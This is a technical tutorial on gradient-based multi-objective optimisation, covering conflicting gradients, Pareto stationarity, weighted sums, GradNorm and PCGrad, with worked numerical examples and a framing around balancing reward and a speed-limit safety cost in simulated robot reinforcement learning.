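# Gradient manipulation for conflicting objectives, and its use in balancing reward and safety

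## What does it mean for training objectives to conflict?

Gradient manipulation is a family of techniques for training one model on several objectives at once. Ordinary training computes a single gradient, a vector with one entry for each adjustable number in the model, and uses it to adjust those numbers slightly. With several objectives, each has its own gradient, and these may point in opposing directions. Gradient manipulation alters or combines the gradients before the model is updated. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), lists examples of the problem in vision networks that perform several tasks on one image, classifiers that must be accurate and fair, and language models that should be helpful and harmless.

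In the velocity tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a simulated legged robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but it is also supposed to stay within a speed limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which still uses these tasks, describes the reward at each time step as a bonus for staying upright, plus the speed in a given direction, minus a penalty for joint torque. Each time step above the speed limit adds 1 to a separate cost, which should total at most 25 over an episode. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Safe Velocity*, the limit is half the maximum speed the agent reaches after training has converged, so the agent that earns the most reward runs well over the limit.

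While the robot is still slow, a small change in its behaviour that adds speed increases the reward without adding cost. Near the limit, the same sort of change increases both, and a change that lowers the cost also lowers the reward. The two objectives are the same in both cases, so whether they conflict depends on how the robot is currently behaving.

### Losses, gradients and steps

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some objective, so lower is better. It depends on the model's parameters, written together as θ, a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The gradient g of the loss at θ is the vector of the loss's slopes along each dimension, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Training therefore moves the parameters in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − ηg, where the step size η is a small positive number.

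Now let there be several losses, L1, L2 and so on, with gradients g1, g2 and so on, and let the training program step against some vector v, however it arrived at v. To first order, meaning that one uses the slopes at θ and ignores curvature, loss number i changes by

−η (gi · v).

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. To first order, the step lowers loss i if the inner product is positive, raises it if the inner product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the inner product is zero.

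Setting v = g2 in the formula gives the effect on objective 1 of a step taken purely for objective 2, which is −η (g1 · g2). The inner product is the same in either order, so if a step for objective 2 worsens objective 1, a step for objective 1 worsens objective 2. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, equivalently define conflict as a negative cosine of the angle between the gradients. This cosine, also called cosine similarity, is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction), but it does not measure the gradients' lengths, which also matter.

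Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the robot, by trial and error, usually to maximise a reward instead of minimising a loss. From here on, g_r is the direction that raises reward and g_c is the direction that lowers cost. Both are directions of improvement, so the update moves along them, and they conflict when g_r · g_c is negative, as before.

### Two gradients in the plane

A model with only two parameters is enough to show most of what follows. Suppose that at the current point the loss gradients are

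g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1).

The gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) conflict because their inner product, 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, is negative. Their lengths are 4 and about 1.41, so their cosine similarity is about −0.71 and the angle between them is 135 degrees. The obvious compromise is to average them, which gives (1.5, 0.5).

| Step against | Inner product with g1 | Inner product with g2 | First-order effect |
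|---|---|---|---|
| g1 = (4, 0) | 16 | −4 | objective 1 improves, objective 2 worsens |
| g2 = (−1, 1) | −4 | 2 | objective 2 improves, objective 1 worsens |
| the average, (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 | objective 1 improves, objective 2 worsens |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | both improve |

A step against the average gradient raises loss 2, even though the average weights both gradients equally, because g1 is longer than g2. The inner product of g2 with the average is half of (g2 · g2 + g1 · g2), here half of 2 − 4, and it is negative whenever g1 · g2 is negative and larger in magnitude than g2's squared length. If we shrink g1 to (1, 0), the angle stays at 135 degrees but the average becomes (0, 0.5). A step against that average lowers loss 2 and, to first order, leaves loss 1 unchanged. The average step therefore harms an objective only when the gradients conflict and their lengths differ enough.

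A step that harms one objective is not necessarily a mistake. Unless the average gradient is zero, a step against it lowers the average loss to first order. If the goal is to lower the average loss, an increase in objective 2's loss may be acceptable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own". They worry about cases where one gradient dominates the other and strong curvature makes the first-order prediction inaccurate.

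In the last row of the table, a step against (1, 2) improves both objectives despite the conflict. The step moves along (−1, −2), which is a common descent direction, meaning that every loss falls along it to first order. The vector (1, 2) came from trial and error. Much of the field starts from the questions of whether a common descent direction exists and how to find one without guessing.

### Pareto optimality and Pareto stationarity

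With a single loss, the better of two solutions is the one with the lower loss, but with two losses, "better" is often undefined. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that if one solution is better on the first task and another is better on the second, nobody can rank them without knowing how much each task matters, which is typically unknown.

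One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so dominated solutions can be discarded. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it. The Pareto optimal solutions form the Pareto set in parameter space, and their loss values form the Pareto front in loss space.

A model with a single parameter θ might have two losses, L1 = θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and L2 = (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The Pareto set is every θ from 0 to 1. Any move within this range lowers one loss and raises the other. For example, moving from θ = 0 to θ = 0.5 raises L1 from 0 to 0.25 and lowers L2 from 1 to 0.25. The point θ = 2 is outside the set because θ = 1 dominates it, with losses of 1 and 0 compared with 4 and 1.

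Pareto optimality compares a solution with every other solution there is, which no training program can do for a neural network. Gradients only give information about the immediate neighbourhood, so gradient methods aim for a weaker, local condition called Pareto stationarity. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, give it in two forms:

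- There is no common descent direction at the point.
- Some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

These two conditions are equivalent. For the first direction, suppose that some weighted average of the gradients is zero and that a common descent direction d also exists. Then gi · d is negative for every i, so the average of these numbers, with the same weights, is also negative. But this average equals the inner product of d with the weighted average of the gradients, which is the zero vector, so it must be zero. Therefore no such d exists.

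For the other half, suppose that no weighted average of the gradients is zero. The weighted averages of two gradients form the line segment between their tips, those of three form a triangle, and so on. By assumption, this shape does not contain the origin. Let v be the shortest weighted average, which is the point of the shape nearest to the origin. Moving from v straight towards any gradient gi stays inside the shape, where no point is closer to the origin than v. Therefore v · (gi − v) ≥ 0, and so gi · v ≥ v · v, which is positive because v is not zero. A small enough step against v therefore lowers every loss. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, steps against exactly this v.

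The second form is easy to picture for two objectives, because a weighted average of two vectors can be zero only if one of them is zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. Two non-zero gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, but they reach stationarity only at 180 degrees. Between those angles, some step still improves both objectives. If gradient manipulation can protect both objectives where a plain average would not, it can do so only in this range. The running example, at 135 degrees, is in the middle of it.

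Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse fails, as Sener and Koltun note. With a single objective, Pareto stationarity just means that the gradient is zero, which is true at a maximum or a poor local minimum as well as at the global minimum. Convexity rules out those maxima and poor local minima, but a stationary point can still fail to be Pareto optimal. Liu and Vicente treat stationarity and Pareto optimality as equivalent for convex losses. Chen and colleagues also require all the weights to be positive, and this extra condition is needed. For example, if L1 = x² and L2 = y², the gradient of L1 is zero at (0, 5), so putting all the weight on L1 gives a zero average and the point is Pareto stationary. But (0, 0) dominates it, because L1 is unchanged there and L2 falls from 25 to 0. Under convexity, stationarity guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which means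 that no other solution is strictly better on every objective at once.

### Conflict is a fact about one point

It is tempting to read a negative inner product as evidence that two goals are at odds. It is evidence of something much narrower. Consider these two losses:

L1 = 4x² − 2xy + ½y² and L2 = 2½x² − 3xy + y².

Both losses are convex and reach their minimum, zero, at the same point, (0, 0), so there is no trade-off between them and the Pareto front is a single point. Yet at (1, 2) their gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the conflicting pair from above. The losses form long, narrow bowls that lie at different angles, and at this point the steepest way down one leads up the side of the other. At (1, 0) the gradients are (8, −2) and (5, −3), which don't conflict because their inner product, 46, is positive.

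These losses also show how accurate the first-order forecast is. At (1, 2) they are 2 and 0.5. A step of size 0.1 against the average gradient should change them to 1.4 and 0.6, but the actual values are about 1.48 and 0.64. The first loss falls and the second rises, as forecast, but curvature leaves both slightly higher than forecast. A step of the same size against (1, 2), which points directly away from the shared minimum, lowers both losses, to 1.62 and about 0.41.

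It is just as easy to assume that objectives are compatible because their gradients agree. In the one-parameter example, at θ = 5, the gradients of θ² and (θ − 1)² are 10 and 8. They have the same sign because both minima lie to the left. The objectives are still incompatible, and their gradients conflict once θ falls below 1. The slow robot is in a similar position. A training run can go on for a long time without any conflict between the reward and safety gradients because the model is still bad at both.

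In practice, training almost always uses a stochastic gradient, which is a noisy estimate of the true gradient from a sample of data or experience. When the true inner product of two objectives' gradients is close to zero, noise alone can give the estimated inner product the wrong sign, so some of the conflicts that a training program detects and corrects may not exist.

### How the idea spread

The mathematics is older than its use in deep learning. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, extended steepest descent to several objectives and proved that it converges to points satisfying first-order necessary conditions for Pareto optimality. Their method needs no weights for the objectives, and with a single objective it reduces to ordinary steepest descent. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*,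 following a first report in 2009, showed how to construct a common descent direction and proved convergence to a Pareto-stationary point. Sener and Koltun (2018) applied MGDA to deep multi-task learning, where one network shares parameters between several tasks. They say it converges to a point on the Pareto set, which is a stronger claim than the one in Désidéri's abstract. Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, and tested it on image tasks and reinforcement learning. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) extended this work to safety in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They presented the conflict between reward and cost gradients as a new problem for the field and tested their method on tasks that included simulated robots with a speed limit.

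## What does a weighted sum of losses do, and what can it miss?

The simplest way to train one model on several objectives is to turn them into a single loss. One chooses a weight for each objective, multiplies each loss by its weight, and trains on the total,

L = w1L1 + w2L2 + …

Combining losses in a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the default choice since multi-task learning began.

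The gradient of the total is the same weighted sum of the separate gradients, so the training program doesn't need to compute each one separately. It gets the combined gradient from a single backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the network's layers. Most specialised alternatives need a gradient for each task, which adds significant memory and running time, according to *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022).

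Weights affect which objectives a step improves. For the conflicting gradients g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the combined gradient is (5w − 1, 1 − w). Its inner products with g1 and g2 are 20w − 4 and 2 − 6w. Both are positive when w lies between 1/5 and 1/3, so any weight in that range gives a common descent direction. Equal weights fall outside it, which is why the plain average harmed objective 2. The range changes as the model's parameters change, so a fixed weight that works at one step may not work at a later one.

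### Why the minimum is Pareto optimal

If all the weights are positive, a global minimum of the weighted sum is Pareto optimal. A solution that dominated it would be at least as good on every loss and strictly better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible.

If some weights are zero, the minimum is guaranteed to be weakly Pareto optimal but may not be Pareto optimal, as in the earlier example with losses x² and y².

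The argument also depends on reaching a global minimum, which gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find. It stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where w1g1 + w2g2 is zero. *A Note on Multiobjective Optimization and Complementarity Constraints* (Leyffer, 2005) gives the example of the losses (x² − 1)² and (x² − 4)². Both have zero slope at x = 0, so every weighted sum is stationary there. But both losses are lower at x = 1, where they are 0 and 9, than at x = 0, where they are 1 and 16.

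### Trade-offs that no weights select

If training finds the global minimum of a weighted sum with positive weights, the solution is Pareto-optimal. However, some Pareto-optimal solutions do not minimise any weighted sum.

Suppose that training could produce only three models, with these pairs of losses:

- A = (0, 1)
- B = (1, 0)
- C = (0.6, 0.6)

C is Pareto optimal, because A is worse than C on the second loss and B is worse on the first. With weight w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sum is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never more than 0.5, so A or B always has a lower sum than C. At equal weights A and B tie, and a tiny change in the weights switches the result from one extreme to the other. Someone who wanted a moderate result on both objectives could not reach C by tuning the weights.

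In a plot of the two losses, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the origin, keeping its slope fixed, and choosing the last achievable point it touches. That point is always A or B, because C and the origin are on opposite sides of the line through A and B. If C were (0.4, 0.4), it would be on the same side as the origin, and minimising the sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

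A weighted sum also misses points on a continuous front that bulges away from the origin. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) described it as already well known that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only when it is convex, and they gave a geometrical argument for this. Convex losses always produce a convex front, but neural network losses are generally not convex in the parameters.

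On an inward-bending front, gradient descent on a weighted sum can minimize one loss while driving the other to its highest value. For example, let L1 = sin θ and L2 = cos θ, with a single parameter θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Every θ in this range is Pareto optimal, since raising θ raises L1 and lowers L2. At 45 degrees, both losses are about 0.71 and the equally weighted sum has zero slope. But this point is the sum's maximum, so any small disturbance sends gradient descent to one end of the range, where one loss is 0 and the other is 1.

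Another way to find a compromise is to minimise L1 subject to a limit on L2, which is the second technique in Leyffer's review. With L2 limited to 0.6, the best of the three models is C. Another option is to choose between A and B by a fair coin toss at each use. This gives expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), which are lower than C's on both objectives. Hu and colleagues show that mixing networks in this way makes the front convex, although each use still runs one of the two extreme models.

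### Evenly spaced weights give uneven trade-offs

Each set of weights gives one trade-off, so mapping the front with a weighted sum requires training repeatedly with different weights. Das and Dennis's second complaint, as Leyffer reports it, is that evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced points on the front.

The weights set the slope of the Pareto front at the selected solution, not the solution's position. A wide range of weights therefore selects almost the same solution where the front bends sharply, while a small change in the weights can move the solution a long way where the front is nearly straight.

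The units of the losses also matter. For L1 = θ² and L2 = (θ − 1)², with weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sum is lowest at θ = 1 − w, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced values of θ. Measuring a squared error in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies it by 100. If L1 is multiplied by 100, the set of Pareto-optimal solutions is unchanged, but the same weights give very different solutions from that set.

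| Weight on L1 | Best θ, original units | Best θ, L1 multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

In the last column, L2 has almost no effect on any of the three solutions. Returning to θ = 0.5 requires a weight of about 0.01 on L1.

Choosing the weights is a practical problem in computer vision, where one network may predict the type of object each pixel shows and how far away it is. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained such networks with a range of fixed weights. At the best weighting, the joint network did better than networks trained on each task alone, but at nearby weightings it did worse on one of the tasks. They add that testing each set of weights often takes days.

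### Small linear networks and large ones

The example of A, B and C was made up. Hu and colleagues asked whether inward-bending fronts also arise in an actual learning problem. They studied k regression tasks with the same inputs and squared-error losses. Their network is linear, with a shared layer of q hidden units followed by a separate output layer for each task. If q is at least k, every task can reach its own best loss at once, so there is no trade-off. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the hidden units. They analysed the two extremes of this second case, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

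For q = 1, each task's best possible linear predictions on the training data form a vector, and these vectors are assumed to be linearly independent. The sign of a vector does not matter, since an output layer can multiply the hidden unit by a negative number. Weighted sums can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some vectors can leave no pair with a negative inner product. This is always possible with two tasks, but not with three tasks whose vectors all have negative inner products with each other, because every choice of flips leaves at least one pair negative. For q = k − 1, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products.

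These conditions are sufficient without assumptions. To prove them necessary, Hu and colleagues assume that the front is connected and that a certain point on it is not at the edge. They need neither assumption for three tasks. They also estimate the probability that the condition for q = 1 holds when the vectors are drawn at random, independently and symmetrically around zero. This probability shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

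When the condition fails, the achievable losses form several curved surfaces, and a Pareto-optimal point can lie in the crease where two of them meet. Weights that select a point must match the slope of the boundary there. A point in the crease would require weights that match two different slopes, so no weights can select it. The unreachable points tend to be the balanced ones. Hu and colleagues tried 100,000 random sets of weights on data from a robot arm, with three tasks and one hidden unit. The solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two tasks, leaving a large gap in the middle of the front. MGDA reached points in that gap.

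It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large networks. The theorems cover only linear networks at two extreme widths, and Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques extend to nonlinear ones. They also prove that a two-layer nonlinear network with nk hidden units, where n is the number of training examples, can fit every label of every task exactly. In that case, the weighted sum misses nothing, because the front is a single point where all the training losses are zero, and any positive weights select it.

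That result applies only to training losses, and only when each task has its own output. There can still be a trade-off in performance on new data, or between objectives that require conflicting values of the same output. For example, the robot with a speed limit chooses a single set of movements, and a wider network won't let it run both above and below the limit. The theorems don't show whether weighted sums miss good compromises in such problems.

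### Weights that change during training

Several methods keep the weighted sum but adjust the weights automatically during training. They cannot learn the weights by minimising the total alone, because the total is smallest when all the weights are zero.

Kendall and colleagues avoid this in uncertainty weighting. They treat each task's errors as random noise with a standard deviation σ that is the same for all inputs but differs between tasks. For two regression tasks, maximising the probability of the data then means minimising

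L1/(2σ1²) + L2/(2σ2²) + log σ1 + log σ2.

The program trains σ1 and σ2 along with the network. A larger σ gives a task a smaller weight, and the logarithms penalise a large σ. Setting the derivative with respect to σ1 to zero gives σ1² = L1, so the weight on loss 1 settles at 1/(2L1). If a change of units makes a loss 100 times larger, its weight becomes 100 times smaller and the two effects cancel.

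The rule also increases a task's weight as its loss falls. If a loss falls from 1 to 0.01, its weight rises from 0.5 to 50. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, found that this acts like a growing step size. In their tests, networks trained quickly at first and then deteriorated. The rule can also favour driving one loss to zero over balancing the two. With σ1 and σ2 at their best values, the objective is ½(log L1 + log L2), up to a constant. For the losses θ² and (θ − 1)², this has a local maximum at the balanced point, θ = 0.5, and falls without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. Noise in real data usually keeps losses above zero, which weakens the effect.

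GradNorm, short for gradient normalisation, works on the lengths of the gradients. At each step the program:

1. measures the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually only at the last layer that the tasks share, and averages these lengths;
2. divides each task's current loss by its initial loss, and divides the result by the average over tasks, which gives a number r that is above 1 for tasks that are learning slowly;
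3. sets each task's target length to the average length times r^α, where α is a number the user chooses;
4. nudges the weights so that the lengths move towards their targets, then rescales the weights to add up to the number of tasks.

With α = 0, the target gradient lengths are all equal. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the weights move towards about 0.52 and 1.48, which makes the weighted sum about (0.61, 1.48). A step in the opposite direction to this vector improves both objectives. A larger α gives longer gradients to tasks that are learning slowly and shorter ones to tasks that are learning quickly.

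Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues tested GradNorm on two artificial tasks that were alike except that one had outputs 100 times larger. With equal weights, the larger task kept the network from learning the smaller one, and GradNorm corrected this by raising the smaller task's weight. They also trained networks on indoor photographs to predict depth, surface orientation and key points of the room's layout, then averaged GradNorm's weights over a run and trained again with those averages as fixed weights. In one network design, the fixed weights did about as well as GradNorm, with a key-point error of 7.69 compared with 7.73, while equal weights gave 8.39. In the other design, GradNorm did better, with an error of 7.32 compared with 7.63 for the fixed weights. At least in the first design, most of the benefit came from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.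 One weakness of GradNorm is that it tends to keep raising the weight of a task that has stopped improving altogether.

Dynamic weight averaging needs only the values of the losses. Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, divide each task's average loss in the last epoch (one pass through the training data) by its average loss in the epoch before. Calling this ratio r_i for task i, they set the weight to

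w_i = K exp(r_i/T) / (exp(r_1/T) + … + exp(r_K/T)),

where K is the number of tasks and T controls how even the weights are. They use T = 2. If one of two losses halves in an epoch and the other does not change, the weights become about 0.88 and 1.12, which is a mild correction. The method is still in use. *M2H* (2025), which trains a network to interpret single camera images, applies it with T = 2 to four losses because it avoids the extra backward passes that GradNorm needs.

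Dynamic weight averaging doesn't correct for differences in the losses' units, though. Multiplying a loss by 100 leaves the ratio of its last two values unchanged, so the weights stay the same and that loss's gradient becomes 100 times longer.

### Length and direction

Adding gradients can go wrong in two ways. One gradient may be much longer than the others and dominate the sum, or the gradients may point in opposing directions. Positive weights change the lengths of gradients but not the angles between them, so (4, 0) and (−1, 1) stay 135 degrees apart whatever their weights.

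With two objectives, scaling the gradients to equal length also removes much of the harm from opposing directions. If both gradients have length 1, the inner product of either one with their sum is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between them. This is positive unless the gradients are exactly opposite, so a small enough step against the sum improves both objectives. Progress is still slower when the gradients partly cancel. At an angle of 135 degrees, their sum has length 0.77, compared with 2 when they point the same way.

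When the two equalised gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel. A program that keeps their lengths equal can therefore stop at any Pareto-stationary point where neither gradient is zero, including points on an inward-bending front that fixed weights cannot select. Which point it reaches depends on where training started and the path it took, so the user has little control over the trade-off.

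Balancing learning speeds can bring the harm back. Suppose GradNorm runs with α = 1, and loss 1 has fallen to 20% of its initial value and loss 2 to 60%. The values of r are 0.5 and 1.5, so the target length for the second gradient is three times that for the first. If the gradients still point along (4, 0) and (−1, 1) and reach these targets, a step against their sum raises loss 1. GradNorm is meant to slow the faster task, but its rule doesn't prevent that task's loss from rising.

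With three or more objectives, a step can harm one of them even when α = 0 and all the gradients have equal lengths. Suppose that two objectives have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (−0.8, 0.6), so all three gradients have length 1. Their sum is (1.2, 0.6), whose inner product with the third gradient is −0.6, so a step against the sum harms the third objective. A weighted sum would improve all three if the third objective's weight were between 1.6 and 2.5 times that of each of the others. That range cannot be found from lengths and learning speeds alone. It depends on the inner products between the gradients, which uncertainty weighting, GradNorm and dynamic weight averaging never compute.

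## How does projecting conflicting gradients work?

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", compares the gradients with one another and changes them only where they conflict. At each training step the program:

1. computes the gradient of every objective and makes a working copy of each;
2. takes the working copy for objective i and goes through the other objectives in random order;
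3. tests, for each other objective j, whether the inner product of the working copy g_i with g_j is negative, and if so replaces g_i by g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j;
4. repeats this for every objective, adds up the finished copies and passes the sum to the optimiser.

Here |g_j|² is the squared length of g_j. The subtraction removes the part of g_i that lies along g_j, so the remainder is at right angles to g_j. To first order, a step against the remainder leaves loss j unchanged. Only the working copies change, and they are compared with the original gradients, as the listing in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows.

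For the running example, g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), the inner product is −4. The squared length of g2 is 2, so the first gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The squared length of g1 is 16, so the second becomes (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their average is (1, 1.5), which has inner products of 4 with g1 and 0.5 with g2. A step against this average improves both objectives, whereas a step against the plain average harmed objective 2.

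This works for any two conflicting gradients that are not exactly opposite. The projected second gradient is perpendicular to g1, so it adds nothing to the inner product of g1 with the sum. The projected first gradient adds |g1|²(1 − cos²φ), where φ is the angle between g1 and g2. This is positive unless the gradients are opposite. The same argument holds for g2. If the gradients are opposite, both projections are zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues allow for this case in their convergence theorem.

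### How projection changes the weights

With two conflicting objectives, the PCGrad sum is also a weighted sum of the original gradients:

(1 − g1 · g2 / |g1|²) g1 + (1 − g1 · g2 / |g2|²) g2.

In the example, the weights are 1.25 and 3, so the first objective has about 29% of the total weight, which is within the range of 1/5 to 1/3 that gives a common descent direction. PCGrad computes new weights like these at each step and gives the larger one to the shorter gradient.

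If the two gradients have the same length, they get the same weight, 1 − cos φ. PCGrad then takes a longer step in the same direction as the plain sum. At 135 degrees, the step is 1.71 times as long. With two objectives, therefore, projection changes the direction of the step only when the gradients conflict and differ in length.

PCGrad's correction is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients, so it is small when they are nearly at right angles. If noise makes a slightly positive inner product look slightly negative, PCGrad changes the step very little.

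### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients slow training when they also differ greatly in length and the curvature along the step is high. They call this combination the "tragic triad". The objective with the larger gradient then improves less than the first-order estimate, and the other objective gets worse by more than estimated.

The two bowl-shaped losses from earlier, which total 2.5 at (1, 2), show the effect.

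| Step of size 0.1 against | Forecast total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| the plain average, (1.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| the PCGrad average, (1, 1.5) | 2.05 | 2.07 |

To first order, the plain step reduces the total loss more than PCGrad because it follows the gradient of the total. But it runs across the steep side of the bowl, so curvature offsets more of that reduction. For these losses, the plain step gives a lower total than PCGrad only at step sizes below about 0.056.

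Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-parameter example in which each loss forms a deep, curved valley. The widely used optimiser Adam reached the floor of one valley and stalled there, where the gradients conflicted, their lengths differed greatly, and the curvature was high. The best solutions were further on, where the two valleys meet.

### When one PCGrad step beats one plain step

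Theorem 2 in Yu and colleagues' paper turns the diagnosis into conditions for two objectives. It compares a plain step of size t against g = g1 + g2 with a step of the same size against the PCGrad sum. Two numbers describe the curvature of the total loss:

- M is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the total loss can change in any direction.
- ℓ is a lower limit on the average curvature along the plain step. It cannot exceed M.

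Two more numbers describe the gradients:

- Φ = 2|g1||g2| / (|g1|² + |g2|²) measures how similar their lengths are. It is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as one dominates.
- ξ = (1 − cos²φ) |g1 − g2|² / |g1 + g2|² combines their angle and lengths.

According to the theorem, the total loss after the PCGrad step is no higher than after the plain step if

(a) cos φ ≤ −Φ,
(b) ℓ ≥ ξM, and
(c) t ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξM).

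Condition (a) requires the gradients to conflict enough, given the difference in their lengths. If the lengths are equal, Φ is 1 and only exactly opposite gradients qualify. The longer one gradient is relative to the other, the less conflict is needed. A little algebra shows that (a) holds exactly when, to first order, the plain step does at least as well as PCGrad. In those cases, PCGrad can do better only because of curvature.

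Condition (b) requires the curvature along the plain step to be at least ξ times the maximum, which is impossible if ξ is above 1. In the running example, Φ is about 0.63 and the cosine is −0.71, so (a) holds, but ξ is 1.3, so (b) fails. If g1 were (10, 0) instead of (4, 0), ξ would be about 0.74, and the curvature would have to be at least 74% of the maximum.

Condition (c) sets a minimum step size. Yu and colleagues present this as desirable, because one hopes to learn quickly. But it is a severe requirement. Their proof shows that the plain step changes the total loss by at least

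(½ℓt² − t)|g|²,

which is zero or more once t reaches 2/ℓ. Condition (c) requires t to be at least that large. The theorem therefore only covers steps so long that the plain update fails to lower the total loss at all, and it does not show that the PCGrad step lowers it either. In the example with g1 = (10, 0), the minimum step is 7.8/M even in the most favourable case, where ℓ equals M. The convergence theorem in the same paper assumes a step of at most 1/M, so the two results never apply to the same step.

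The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the table above, PCGrad gives the lower total even though (b) fails. Yu and colleagues describe the conditions in their Theorem 3 as both necessary and sufficient, but these bowl-shaped losses are a counterexample. The proof compares an upper bound on the loss after the PCGrad step with a lower bound on the loss after the ordinary step, and PCGrad can give the lower loss even when that upper bound is above the lower bound.

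To see whether the triad occurs in practice, Yu and colleagues trained a network on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, and took measurements over the first 100 iterations. Curvature stayed positive and rose. Among iterations with conflicting gradients, condition (a) held most of the time until the network with PCGrad began to learn the second task, and less often after that. This supports the diagnosis in one case. For condition (b), they counted how often ξ was at most 1, which is necessary but not sufficient for (b), and they do not report checking (c).

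### What goes wrong with three objectives

With three or more objectives, removing one conflict can restore another. Take three gradients of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.866)
- c = (−0.5, −0.866)

Projecting a against b gives (0.75, 0.433), which is at right angles to b. Its inner product with c is −0.75, so it conflicts with c, and projecting it against c gives about (0.375, −0.217). This removes the conflict with c, but the inner product with b is now −0.375, so the vector conflicts with b again. PCGrad has already projected against b and doesn't do so a second time. Projecting a against c first and then b gives about (0.375, 0.217), which conflicts with c but not with b.

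The gradients a, b and c add up to zero, so this point is Pareto stationary and no method could improve all three objectives. But the same thing happens where improvement is possible. Suppose the model has a third parameter and each gradient has a third entry of 0.1. The plain average is then (0, 0, 0.1), and a step against it slightly improves all three objectives. If PCGrad always processes the objectives in the order a, b, c, its sum is about (−0.35, −0.20, 0.66). This has an inner product of −0.29 with a, so the step raises the first loss, which the plain step would have lowered.

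The order matters because each working copy is guaranteed not to conflict only with the last gradient it was projected against. With the fixed order, the copies of a and b are both projected against c last, so the step doesn't harm the third objective but does harm the first. Random orders spread the harm among the objectives but do not prevent it. Each of the three gradients can be projected against the other two in two orders, giving eight combinations, and in six of them the step harms one of the objectives. Averaged over all eight, the step improves all three.

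Yu and colleagues compared random and fixed orders on a set of 50 robot tasks and found that the random order did significantly better.

### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues got their most striking results on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. They used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train one network on a set of 10 tasks (MT10) and another on a set of 50 (MT50). With PCGrad, the networks solved all the tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50, whereas without it they learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set.

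Separate networks, one for each task, eventually reached the same success rates as PCGrad's single network, but they needed about 2 million more samples of experience on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. PCGrad required more computation, with training taking a day instead of 12 hours on MT10 and five days instead of three on MT50.

PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the gradient. An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, tested each change separately. One variant used PCGrad's direction with the plain gradient's length, and the other did the reverse. Both did worse than the full method. The variant that changed only the length did much worse, performing about as well as GradNorm. At least on these tasks, the change of direction accounted for most of the benefit.

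The results on images were more modest. Yu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, into 20 classification tasks. A single network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. Routing networks, which learn to send each task through different parts of the model, reached 74.7% without PCGrad and 77.5% with it. The routing comparison is the better test of PCGrad because it uses the same type of network with and without the method.

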